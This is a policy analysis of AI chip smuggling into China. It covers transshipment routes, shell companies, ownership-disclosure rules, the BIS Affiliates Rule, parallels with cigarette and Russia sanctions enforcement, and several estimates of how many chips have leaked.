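All these studies look for inconsistent records, such as an import with no matching export, or a product that enters and leaves a province unchanged. The method works best when one side of the trade has no reason to lie. Hong Kong exporters paid China's tariffs only indirectly if at all, so their declarations gave Fisman and Wei fairly reliable figures to compare with the importers' declarations.

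With AI chips, the exporter has a reason to lie about the cargo, but an importer in Shenzhen breaks no American rule by telling Chinese customs that a crate contains Nvidia servers. Chinese import records could therefore be accurate even when the export records are false. But since Beijing began restricting some Nvidia chips itself, some importers have had a reason to hide them too. If the exporter and the importer both write "adapters", comparing their records won't expose the false declaration.

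A gap between two countries' trade records can also come from the side an analyst least suspects. Since the late 1990s, the United States has recorded more imports from China and Hong Kong than they have recorded exports to the United States. *Evasion Behaviors of Exporters and Importers* (2012) traces much of this gap to Chinese exporters who under-reported their sales to avoid paying VAT at home, not to smuggling by American importers.

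The international customs code has categories for computers and their parts, but none for servers with H100s. If the records had not named the chips, the 50 shipments that C4ADS traced would have been indistinguishable from the rest of the billions of dollars of computer equipment that Vietnam, India and Malaysia trade with China. Investigators can use trade data to choose which routes and companies to examine, but they need the companies' own records to prove an individual case. Many Vietnamese firms do not keep records detailed enough to show whether a product merely passed through Vietnam, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

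### When one hub tightens

None of these studies measures how much illegal trade moves elsewhere when one hub becomes stricter, but they do show that traders respond to incentives. Between 1996 and 2001, China's average tariff fell from about 24% to 16%, and the share of exports to China going through Hong Kong fell from 26% to 20%. The main estimate is that the tariff cuts explain about two of those six points.

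The White House lists more than 40 countries with a raised risk of transshipment, including Mexico, Vietnam, Georgia and Kenya. Their combined share of American imports rose as US tariffs made direct imports from China more expensive and China's share fell, though much of that trade was lawful. In Vietnam, rerouting began to climb between three and seven quarters after a tariff announcement and peaked after the eleventh quarter. A government that closes a route may therefore gain a year or two before the replacement is fully running. That is a guess based on tariffs on ordinary goods, and a smuggler who already has companies in several countries could switch in weeks.

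Goods can also pass through more than one transit country. Mexico News Daily's *Vietnam’s exports to Mexico double amid fears of Chinese tariff-dodging* describes worries that goods now pass through both Vietnam and Mexico on their way to the United States. Iyoha and colleagues expect such routes to be rare because every extra stop adds shipping costs. Those costs matter much more for furniture than for chips. If another flight costs $10 a kilogram, it adds $1,300 to the cost of moving a 130-kilogram server, less than 1% of the $200,000 its chips are worth.

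When smugglers switch routes, a crackdown looks more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 smuggled chips a month pass through Malaysia, and new checks there cut the number to 200. Malaysia can report an 80% fall, but if smugglers send 600 of the other 800 through Thailand, the number reaching China has fallen by only 20%. Judging by the routes in court cases and trade data, smugglers could also have used Singapore, Taiwan, India, Vietnam and Canada. BIS's November 2026 licence rule covers five countries at once, which at least removes the advantage of switching among them.

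### How easy it is to buy an untraceable company

Someone in the transit country has to order the goods and sign for them. In the chip prosecutions, this was usually a company that looked independent of the Chinese buyer. Specialised agents set up such companies for clients worldwide, and international standards require the agents to check who their clients are, normally with a certified copy of a passport.

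The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether the agents do so, and published the results in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted a company and as much confidentiality as possible, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries. Some emails came from a supposed citizen of a rich country with little corruption. Others hinted that the client might be hiding bribes or financing terrorism, mentioned the legal requirements, or offered extra money to avoid the paperwork. The researchers chose at random which agents received which emails, so differences in the replies must come from the emails.

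Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. If the replies were independent, a client who received five would have had about a 71% chance (1 − 0.78⁵) of finding at least one agent who asked for no documents. Because a client needs only one such agent, the care taken by the majority gives little protection.

Agents were less likely to answer the emails that hinted at terrorism, but those who did answer were less likely to ask for identification, the reverse of what a risk-based check should produce. Telling agents about the rules, or even the penalties, made no difference. Offering to pay extra made them much less likely to ask for documents. Agents in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands followed the standard more often than those in the United States and Britain, perhaps because rich countries had spent years pressing the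 havens to enforce it.

The experiment measured replies to a first email, and some agents would probably have asked for documents before handing over a company. It is also more than ten years old. Since then, the main countries on the chip routes have all introduced rules about recording who owns a company, but one has largely withdrawn its rule.

### Who has to name the owner

The United States has withdrawn most of its requirement that companies disclose their real owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, which expected about 32 million companies to file. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. The rule now covers only foreign companies that register to do business in an American state, and they do not have to name owners who are American.

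| Place | Who must record their owners | Where the record is | Usual ownership threshold | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Since March 2025, only foreign companies registered there | Treasury | 25% | Authorities and, with consent, banks |
| Hong Kong | Locally formed companies, since 2018 | Each company's own files | 25% | Law enforcement officers |
| Singapore | Most companies, since 2017 | Company registrar, since 2020 | 25% | Authorities |
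| Malaysia | Most companies, since 2024 | Company registrar | 20% | Authorities |

A Hong Kong officer who wants to know who controls a company has to ask the company itself, which alerts it to the inquiry. Singapore and Malaysia avoid this by each keeping a central record of who controls companies. In 2025 Singapore also began requiring nominee directors, who lend their names to a company that someone else runs, to tell the registrar whom they act for. Both countries now require more disclosure of ownership than the United States, where the Colorado exporter whose address turned out to be a co-working space would not have to name its owners to the Treasury.

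Even a central register of companies' controllers contains only what the companies declare. Five partners with 19% each all fall below the disclosure thresholds, though a company should also name anyone who controls it by other means. A server maker in California cannot look up who controls a Singaporean buyer, because only the authorities can see that register. The seller can buy the public list of directors and shareholders, but that list may show only nominees and another company.

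A customs order that President Trump signed in 2026 also deals with ownership disclosure, but it targets importers who evade tariffs, whereas the companies concealing information in the American chip cases were exporters. The White House says that CBP has not yet put the whole order into effect.

### Why blacklists fall behind

Officials have to collect evidence against each organisation before adding it to BIS's Entity List. Suppose this takes a year, and a broker can replace a listed company with a new one in a week. Each listing then stops the broker for one week in 52, or about 2% of the time. Listing hurts a manufacturer with factories and a reputation much more, because it cannot move its business to a new company in a week. BIS began listing some addresses in 2024, but a broker can change addresses as easily as company names.

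Sales to affiliates of listed companies are harder to excuse, because the link is often easy to see. The law firm Fenwick explains that BIS's restrictions on a listed company traditionally did not extend to its subsidiaries. A listed Chinese firm could therefore set up a subsidiary in Singapore to order goods that the parent could not.

BIS tried to close this gap on 30 September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule. The rule copied the Treasury's "50% rule" for financial sanctions, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). Any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties would face the same restrictions as its owners, without BIS having to name it. Kharon, which sells ownership data to exporters, explains that BIS adds up the stakes of different listed owners, so two listed firms with 25% each are enough. The count starts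 afresh at each further level. If listed firms own half of company C, and C owns half of company D, the rule covers D too, although the listed firms' share of D is only a quarter.

| Buyer | Covered by the Affiliates Rule? |
|---|---|
| Foreign company with one listed owner holding 60% | Yes |
| Foreign company with two listed owners holding 25% each | Yes |
| Foreign company with one listed owner holding 49% | No, but the seller must look more closely |
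| Unlisted parent of a listed company | No |
| American company wholly owned by a listed foreign company | No |
| Broker's shell company with no listed owner | No, though acting as a front for a listed company is already illegal |

Most of the known chip fronts would fall in the last two rows. The Affiliates Rule would not apply to Hao Global or Janford Realtor because both were American, and prosecutors have not said that a listed company owned half of either one. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The rule would not apply to those American companies either.

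The rule would also add less for AI chips than for other goods, because sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries already need a licence. It would mainly affect equipment that needs a licence only when the buyer is a listed company, such as ordinary servers and networking gear.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. The United States suspended it for all countries from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. According to Thomson Reuters, BIS estimated that the one-year suspension would save about 245 licence applications. That is few for a rule that could reach thousands of subsidiaries, but exporters might have stopped selling to many affiliates instead of applying for licences. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. On the same day,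 China extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American organisations for two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported. The rule's return therefore depends as much on the trade talks as on its merits as an enforcement tool.

If the rule does return, its clause on missing information may affect sellers most. A seller who knows that a listed company owns part of a buyer would have to find out how much, and apply for a licence if it could not. At present, a seller who cannot establish the size of the stake may still go ahead, which helps smugglers. Under the rule, a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia with a listed shareholder would have to show the seller its ownership records or wait for BIS to decide on a licence.

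## How does policing AI chips differ from policing fakes?

Counterfeiters and chip smugglers rely on much the same freight firms, transit countries and shell companies, but they move different goods, and the law in the destination country differs too. Some of these differences make chips harder to police than fakes, and others make them easier.

### What makes chips harder to police

GAO found in a 2007 audit of American customs that physical examination is the best way to identify a fake, and the trademark owner can often settle a doubtful case. Examining a smuggled H100 would show that the chip is genuine. Nvidia could tell from the serial number who first bought it, but whether anyone has broken the law depends on who gets it next. Finding a chip in China is also weaker evidence of smuggling than it used to be, because since January 2026 an H200 there may have arrived under an American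 licence.

Opening the box still helps when the smuggler has lied about the contents. Chinese sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS. An officer who finds GPUs in a box labeled as tea can act on the false declaration. But if the papers correctly list servers for a company in Malaysia, and the only lie is about what the company will do with them, the contents will match the papers.

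A handbag is counterfeit from the moment someone attaches the trademark without permission, so every officer on its route could in principle recognise it. But a server may become contraband only when, for example, a warehouse in Malaysia ships it on to a restricted destination, although the original export was already a crime if the buyer planned this from the start.

The most important difference is probably the law at the destination. The United States and the EU forbid imports of counterfeits, so their customs officers get a last chance to stop them. The estimate that customs stops perhaps 1% to 5% of fakes comes from seizures at those borders. Chips smuggled into China face no such check because Chinese customs does not enforce American rules, and Epoch AI notes that selling controlled chips is legal there.

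CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers of whole servers who gave their stock claimed an average of around 1,200 GPUs. CNAS considers the stock figures unreliable, and sellers can advertise goods they do not have. Still, a dealer who advertised fake watches this openly in Paris would risk a test purchase by the brand and a visit from the police.

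### What makes chips easier to police

Nobody has a list of the workshops that make fake handbags, whereas Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips that smugglers want, and a small group of companies builds them into servers. These companies can all refuse orders, and they all keep sales records. CNAS sees a weakness in their lack of the defence industry's long experience of exporting sensitive goods.

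They also give each unit a serial number. A smuggler can peel off a sticker, but the number is also stored in the electronics, so software can read it once the machine is running. This allows a kind of stocktaking that isn't possible with fakes. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs. According to a press report that Epoch AI quotes, Nvidia later catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 of them.

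136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

More than a third of the GPUs were therefore unaccounted for. They could have been in storage, at another site or lawfully resold, and Epoch AI's lowest estimate of diversion by Megaspeed is zero. But from the count, investigators know how many GPUs the company has to explain.

Large systems are also hard to hide. A server with eight H100s draws around 10 kilowatts at full load. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs, weighs about 1.4 tonnes, draws roughly 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. The 2,400 H100s that a broker ordered for a Chinese appliance company would fill 300 servers and need about 3 megawatts, not counting cooling. A buyer of that many chips wants technicians, spare parts and software fixes, and the maker can refuse to provide them for any serial number it sold to someone else.

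Before shipping, sellers can check whether a buyer is able to meet these needs. Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it was buying. If that is true, asking for its electricity contract might have exposed the scheme sooner than counting boxes in a warehouse, because dummy servers could pass the count.

Few organisations can use thousands of GPUs, whereas millions of people buy fake shoes. Having fewer potential buyers to check helps enforcement only so much, because the final buyers are in China, where American officials can hardly inspect them. It helps more in the transit country, where only a handful of firms could plausibly need 2,000 servers.

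Smugglers can avoid most of these checks by keeping orders small. According to Epoch AI, one vendor told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. An ordinary data centre could house the 25 to 40 servers needed for that many chips. Epoch AI's list of cases also includes a college student with six chips.

| Point of comparison | Counterfeits | AI chips | Chips are |
|---|---|---|---|
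| Evidence of the offence | The good itself | The buyer and the destination | Harder to police |
| When the offence becomes visible | As soon as someone examines the good | Often only after an apparently lawful export | Harder |
| Law at the destination | Forbids the import | China allows the sale | Harder |
| Makers | Many and hidden | A few known companies | Easier |
| Serial numbers | Missing or copied | Unique, with the maker's records behind them | Easier |
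| Size and power needs | Mostly small, none | Large for racks, small for loose chips | Easier for racks only |
| Final buyers | Millions | Far fewer, but mostly out of reach | Slightly easier |

Customs officers are likely to stop a smaller share of chips than of fakes, but investigators have a better chance of discovering chip smuggling afterwards. How much better is uncertain, because it depends on whether sellers and governments use the records. Two other trades in genuine goods resemble chip smuggling more closely than counterfeiting does, and figures are available for both on what happened after governments acted.

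### Cigarettes that disappeared in transit

In the 1990s smugglers brought large quantities of genuine American-brand cigarettes into the EU. The cigarettes left the factory lawfully, and the manufacturer was paid whether or not they were later smuggled. The buyers had usually avoided tax by claiming to export the cigarettes, which then disappeared on the way and turned up on European streets.

The EU and ten of its member states sued Philip Morris and other cigarette makers in New York, accusing them of taking part in smuggling. An American court dismissed the smuggling claims in 2002 because American courts need not enforce another country's taxes, and an appeal failed in January 2004. That July, Philip Morris settled with the EU, agreeing to pay about $1 billion over 12 years and to control what happened to its cigarettes after it sold them. Japan Tobacco signed a similar agreement in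 2007, followed by British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco in 2010. The four companies made more than 80% of the cigarettes sold legally in the EU.

The European Commission's *Technical Assessment of the Experiences with Applying the Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement* (2016) describes what Philip Morris had to do.

- It could sell only to contractors it had investigated and approved.
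- It could sell no more cigarettes for a market than smokers there were likely to buy.
- It had to put a scannable code on every master case, a box of 10,000 cigarettes, and record the case's movements as far as the first buyer.
- It had to restrict cash payments and payments from third parties, which can hide the real customer.
- It had to pay the lost tax whenever a member state seized at least 50,000 of its genuine cigarettes at once, even if it had done nothing wrong.

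Under the European Commission's *Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement and General Release* (2004), Philip Morris had to pay five times the cigarette tax if seizures of its genuine cigarettes exceeded 90 million in a year, the yearly average for 2001 and 2002. A shipping container holds about 10 million cigarettes, on which the tax averages some €2 million, so the payment was about €10 million per container. An amendment later raised the limit to 450 million, and the company never reached it.

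Seizures of genuine Philip Morris cigarettes fell by 84% between 2006 and 2014.

| Year | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine cigarettes seized (millions) | 116 | 99 | 77 | 123 | 60 | 27 | 23 | 18 | 19 |

The timing makes it hard to credit the agreement with all of this. According to its preamble, bulk smuggling of the company's brands had already been "greatly reduced" before anyone signed. Seizures of those brands were higher in 2009 than in 2006, and most of the fall came in the following two years. Weaker policing can't explain the fall either, because seizures of all cigarettes fell by only about a quarter between 2005 and 2014. The Commission thought better control by the company and stronger enforcement had probably pushed smugglers towards other products, but concluded that nobody could prove the cause.

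The figures are also open to dispute. Only seizures of 50,000 cigarettes or more counted, and smugglers had moved to smaller loads. *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* (Joossens, Gilmore and colleagues, 2015) reported that the average seizure in Poland in 2011 was about 5,200 cigarettes. The manufacturers also judged whether seized cigarettes were genuine, and they saved money on each one they called fake. They called 78% fake. In 2011 Philip Morris International said that fakes made up 92% of seizures of its brands, while a study it had commissioned estimated that fakes made up 16% of the illicit Philip Morris cigarettes that Europeans smoked.

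The Commission answered that one large member state had checked 124 of the companies' verdicts and found no errors. Both claims can be true if counterfeiters ship by the container and smugglers of genuine cigarettes use cars and vans. That would also explain why, by the company's own data, its genuine brands still made up 21% of all illicit cigarettes in the EU in 2011, when so few were turning up in large seizures. The agreement probably reduced container loads of genuine cigarettes, but it did much less to reduce small loads from neighbouring countries, where a pack could cost a tenth as much.

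The research company Euromonitor estimated that the EU's illicit market grew from 64 billion to 66 billion cigarettes in the five years to 2014, while legal sales shrank. Smugglers turned to "cheap whites", little-known brands made legally outside the EU that have almost no legal sales inside it. By 2013, eight of the ten most seized brands were cheap whites. Criminals have since opened illegal factories in almost every member state, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026). The auditors found that nobody had fully assessed the two agreements still in force, with British American Tobacco and Imperial, and that their usefulness "has not been clearly demonstrated".

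The cigarette precedent fits whole server racks best. Like container loads of cigarettes, they come from a few manufacturers, travel in large consignments and go first to a buyer whom the manufacturer can investigate. A rule against selling a data centre more servers than it can power would closely match the rule against selling a market more cigarettes than its smokers could consume.

Cigarettes are a misleading guide to policing AI chips. EU officers seized cigarettes and sent the details to the manufacturer, but China has no reason to report smuggled servers to Nvidia. Cigarette tracking also usually stopped at the first buyer, and in the Supermicro case the first buyer was allegedly a front.

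The remaining difference favours chip enforcement. A smoker who can't get a smuggled Marlboro can smoke a cheap white, but a Chinese AI company has fewer good substitutes for Nvidia's chips. CNAS counted 22 notable AI models developed solely in China, and only two of them had been trained on Chinese chips. Its data end in early 2025, and Chinese chipmakers have had time to improve since.

### Western electronics in Russia

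After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and several other countries banned exports of many electronics and industrial goods to Russia. They agreed on a list of the 50 types of goods Russia most needs for weapons, from processors to ball bearings and machine tools. Russia, like China, has no intention of enforcing export controls against itself, and many of the countries the goods pass through do not enforce the ban either.

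Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) adds up what other countries reported sending there. It estimates that these reports cover 97–98% of Russia's imports of the listed goods, although Hong Kong's figures are incomplete and those of the United Arab Emirates are missing. The value of these imports fell by more than half for an extended period, while Russia's arms factories needed more of the goods. China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%.

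Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, tried to separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the war. They used Russian customs records to compare imports of products from countries that had banned their export with imports of products that no one had banned, before and after the invasion. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed all imports equally, such as a weaker economy. Imports of the banned combinations of product and country, such as German bearings, fell by 55%. An earlier version of the paper put that fall at 62%, but total imports of the sanctioned products from all countries fell by only 27%, so other countries had made up for much of the loss.

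*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found a less favourable result for the sanctions, with countries outside them fully replacing the lost supply for a third of sanctioned products and two-thirds of "strategic" ones. This need not contradict the fall in total value, because a count of products gives a minor type of sensor the same weight as processors. But it shows that averages can hide products for which the sanctions failed completely.

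Russia's semiconductor imports were among those that recovered quickly, at least in value. In December 2022 the US Commerce Department estimated that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70%, but customs records bought by Reuters showed the declared value of imports rising sharply (The Moscow Times, 2022). According to the website Re: Russia, imports rose from $587 million in the last quarter of 2021 to $947 million in the same quarter of 2022. China shipped $828 million of the later total, but the records list it as the place of manufacture for only $247 million and give no origin for most of the shipments.

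Part of the increase came from higher prices. *From sanctions to price surges*, by Korhonen and Simola (2025) of the Bank of Finland, found that Russia was paying more for sanctioned goods even when they came from countries without sanctions. Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024 and by 9% for other buyers, according to The Moscow Times (2025). At an 87% higher price, $100 buys what $53 bought before. Some of the price rise may reflect purchases of better models, but import values clearly overstate how much Russia received.

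Risinger and Hilgenstock found a far larger gap by comparing what Russia paid for the listed goods with what China's other customers paid. By 2025 Russia was paying about 300% more. But for most of the war, it paid less than 50% more than the rest of the world paid all its suppliers.

The two results are compatible, partly because Russia's other suppliers charged it little or nothing extra for the most valuable groups of goods. The results also use different benchmarks. If a part costs $1 for China's ordinary customers, $3 on average worldwide and $4 for Russia, Russia's mark-up is 300% over the ordinary Chinese price and 33% over the world average. Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that the sanctions caused the difference, and they saw no immediate jump in prices after the United States threatened foreign banks with sanctions in December 2023.

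### Hong Kong's role, and the lesson for loose chips

Much of the electronics trade with Russia moved to Hong Kong. Hong Kong, rather than mainland China, replaced the volumes of processors and other integrated circuits that sanctioning countries had supplied, which suggests that Western-made chips were still arriving by a new route. Carnegie Endowment (2023) cites a press investigation that found exports of American chips from Hong Kong and China to Russia had risen tenfold in 2022, to about $570 million. In *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia*, Kossek and Stewart (2024) report that the electronics reaching Russia in 2024 were still mostly Western brands, but they also saw signs that buying them had become more expensive and complicated.

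Hong Kong's government says it enforces only United Nations sanctions, and none of those cover this trade. In *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), the Ukrainian research group StateWatch found that 38% of the supplier companies it examined had started after the invasion, and that Russians or citizens of other former Soviet states had founded more than 20%. StateWatch also found that over 7,600 shipments of parts made by the Swiss company STMicroelectronics went through Hong Kong to Russia in two years. The shipments were worth $80.2 million, or about $10,500 each. Most of the parts came from factories in Malaysia, China and Morocco, so they never went through European customs.

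Loose AI chips fit this pattern well. They too are genuine goods made in Asia and small enough for ordinary air freight, and they pass through distributors and young trading companies until the maker can no longer track them. The Russian figures suggest that such a trade can shrink and become more expensive but still survive for years when neither the buyer's government nor the main hub helps to stop it.

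However, the fall of more than half is a poor forecast for chips, because most of it came from lawful exporters in the sanctioning countries, whose direct sales to Russia almost disappeared. Lawful sales of the most powerful AI chips to China also ended in 2022 and 2023, so new checks against smugglers would start from the trade that remained. Official figures can also fall faster than the real supply. Russian customs data show 37,000 Intel and AMD processors arriving in 2024, down from 537,000 a year earlier, but TechSpot reports that others kept coming through unofficial channels.

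The parts also differ. The average STMicroelectronics shipment was worth less than half as much as one H100. Many drone components cost a few dollars and have no individual serial number, so investigators who find one in the wreckage may learn little besides its maker. An H100's serial number can lead them to its first buyer. Russia's arms factories need only small quantities of components for each weapon, which helps explain why Ukrainian authorities still regularly find Western parts in Russian weapons, whereas training a large AI model takes thousands of matching chips in one place.

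## How many AI chips are leaking?

Smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate of April 2026, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because analysts can't observe smuggling directly. They start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found, then estimate how many chips those cases miss.

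In June 2025, CNAS estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips leaked in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published after the Supermicro charges of March 2026, put the total at 452,000 H100 equivalents.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 | 90% range of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips (about 103,000 H100e) | None | None | None |
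| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

All three use Monte Carlo simulations. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range that the analysts consider plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range leaves out the highest and lowest 5%. Medians don't add up the way ordinary sums do, which is why Epoch AI's figures for the two years come to less than its total. The method shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the total, but it can't correct an input range that the analysts guessed wrongly.

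### Counting the alleged diversions

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from 12 alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The H100e figure is higher because many of the chips are B200s, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100s. In the Supermicro case, for example, Epoch AI assumed that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips and that half were B200s.

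40,000 × 2.5 + 40,000 × 1 = 140,000 H100e

Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips come to about 111,000 H100e by the same method, because Epoch AI assumed that 80% were B200s. These two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the total.

Some of the allegations may be false or exaggerated, so Epoch AI discounted them in two steps. It first set a range for the doubtful cases. For Supermicro, it assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. Prosecutors specify only $510 million worth, but they also allege that "most" of the servers went there. The size of the order supports this allegation. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, names the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and notes that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. For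 Megaspeed, Epoch AI assumed that between none and all of the missing chips went to China.

Second, Epoch AI applied a general discount for inaccurate reporting, assuming that 80% of what remained was accurate, with a range of 61% to 94%.

Taking the midpoint of each range approximates the result. Three-quarters of Supermicro's 141,000 H100e is about 106,000, and half of Megaspeed's 111,000 is about 55,000. The other ten cases add 30,000, for a total of 191,000, and 80% of that is 153,000 H100e. So about 54% of the alleged 282,000 remains after both discounts.

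### From the known chips to all chips

The step from known chips to all chips depends on the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that anyone has ever discovered.

Total smuggled = alleged diversions × share that is accurate ÷ detection rate

If 153,000 is an accurate count of the smuggled chips investigators have found, and they have found a quarter of all smuggled chips, the real total is about 610,000. The table shows this calculation for Epoch AI's middle detection rate and both ends of its range. The last column applies only the general 80% discount, for readers who accept the allegations against Supermicro and Megaspeed in full.

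| Detection rate | Total if 54% is accurate | Total if 80% is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e | 2.3 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e | 900,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e | 280,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's own simulation of this first estimate has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the middle column. The total depends far more on the detection rate than on the accuracy of the allegations. It changes eightfold across the range of detection rates, but by about half between the two accuracy figures.

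Epoch AI's main text gives a detection rate of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. Using 60% instead of 80% would raise the low end of the estimated total from 190,000 to about 255,000. The high end would not change, because both ranges start at 10%.

### Where the 25% comes from

No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI drew on research into other hidden offences, which put the detection rate at 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considered these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. Chip smugglers, like tax evaders, leave behind invoices, bank transfers and false declarations.

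There are reasons to think the real rate is lower. A tax office receives a return from most taxpayers every year and can audit any of them, but BIS has no such power over a cloud company in Bangkok and depends on the host government to arrange a visit. Discovery also takes time. The Supermicro scheme allegedly ran for 29 months before prosecutors filed charges, so by April 2026 investigators had had little time to find chips that left in late 2025.

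There are also reasons to expect a higher rate, mainly that large schemes are easier to find than small ones. Suppose smugglers run four schemes of 100,000 chips each and 100 schemes of 1,000 chips each, and investigators discover half of the large schemes and a tenth of the small ones. They would have found 12% of the schemes (12 of 104) but 42% of the chips (210,000 of 500,000). The figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud could therefore understate the share of chips discovered if they count offences instead of money.

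These arguments do not exactly offset each other, and 25% is only a reasonable guess. Each new discovery raises both the number of known chips and the detection rate, so adding the new case to the total and dividing by 25% again would count its chips four times.

### What Megaspeed does to the total

The middle estimate depends heavily on whether one company, Megaspeed, diverted its chips. At a 25% detection rate, the same calculation gives about 430,000 H100e if Megaspeed diverted none and about 790,000 if it diverted all 50,000 missing chips.

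The evidence since April is mixed. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Nvidia also told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist in November, according to i24NEWS's *Firms tied to Alice Huang listed $270 million in AI servers* (2026). On 3 December, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, after Megaspeed blocked some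 attempts to inspect shipments.

A full count by Nvidia would establish how many chips are leaking, but Nvidia has an interest in the answer because it sold the chips. Epoch AI's assumption of zero to 50,000 still seems right.

### Counting sellers in China

Epoch AI's second estimate is based on sales in China, where smuggled chips usually reach buyers through dealers who advertise. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer.

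Epoch AI based its estimate of the number of dealers on news reports. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI used ranges of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips a year per dealer. It assumed that dealers handle about 82% of the trade.

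Both ranges are lopsided, so the natural middle value is the geometric mean, which differs from the low and high ends by the same factor. The geometric means are about 75 dealers and about 1,565 chips sold per dealer.

75 × 1,565 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips in 2024

The simulation gives a somewhat higher total because a few very large dealers can raise it much more than small ones can lower it. For April to July 2025, when the United States had banned the H20, Epoch AI allowed for dealers selling up to 40,000 chips a year. The *Financial Times* had reported that Chinese buyers bought over $1 billion of smuggled chips in those months, nearly $400 million from one company, Gate of the Era.

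The estimate from dealers has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. To combine it with the estimate from diversions, Epoch AI averaged pairs of random results from the two, giving more weight to the diversions because indictments contain specific quantities. This averaging raises the median because an extremely high result pulls an average up further than a low one can pull it down. It also narrows the range, and the combined low end of 290,000 is higher than that of either the diversion estimate (180,000) or the dealer estimate (230,000).

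That narrowing is justified only if the two estimates' errors are independent. But the estimates rely on some of the same evidence, since five of the 12 alleged diversions also appear among the sales in China, and some of the servers in the *Financial Times* report may be the same ones as in the Supermicro case. If press reports exaggerated the trade, both estimates are too high, so the low end should be closer to 200,000 on the evidence available in April.

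### Why agreement between the estimates proves little

The three groups' medians are fairly close, and each lies well within the others' ranges. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because the estimates are not independent. Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of dealers, and most of its assumptions about their sales, from CNAS. ChinaTalk used the CNAS median as its figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. If CNAS overestimated what a typical dealer sells, all three totals are too high.

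ChinaTalk also treated CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, but they equal only about 103,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion, because CNAS assumed that a third of them were not H100s or H200s. Different assumptions about which chips were smuggled explain much of the gap between the totals. Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than the combined CNAS and ChinaTalk figures in chips but 47% higher in H100e, mainly because Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s.

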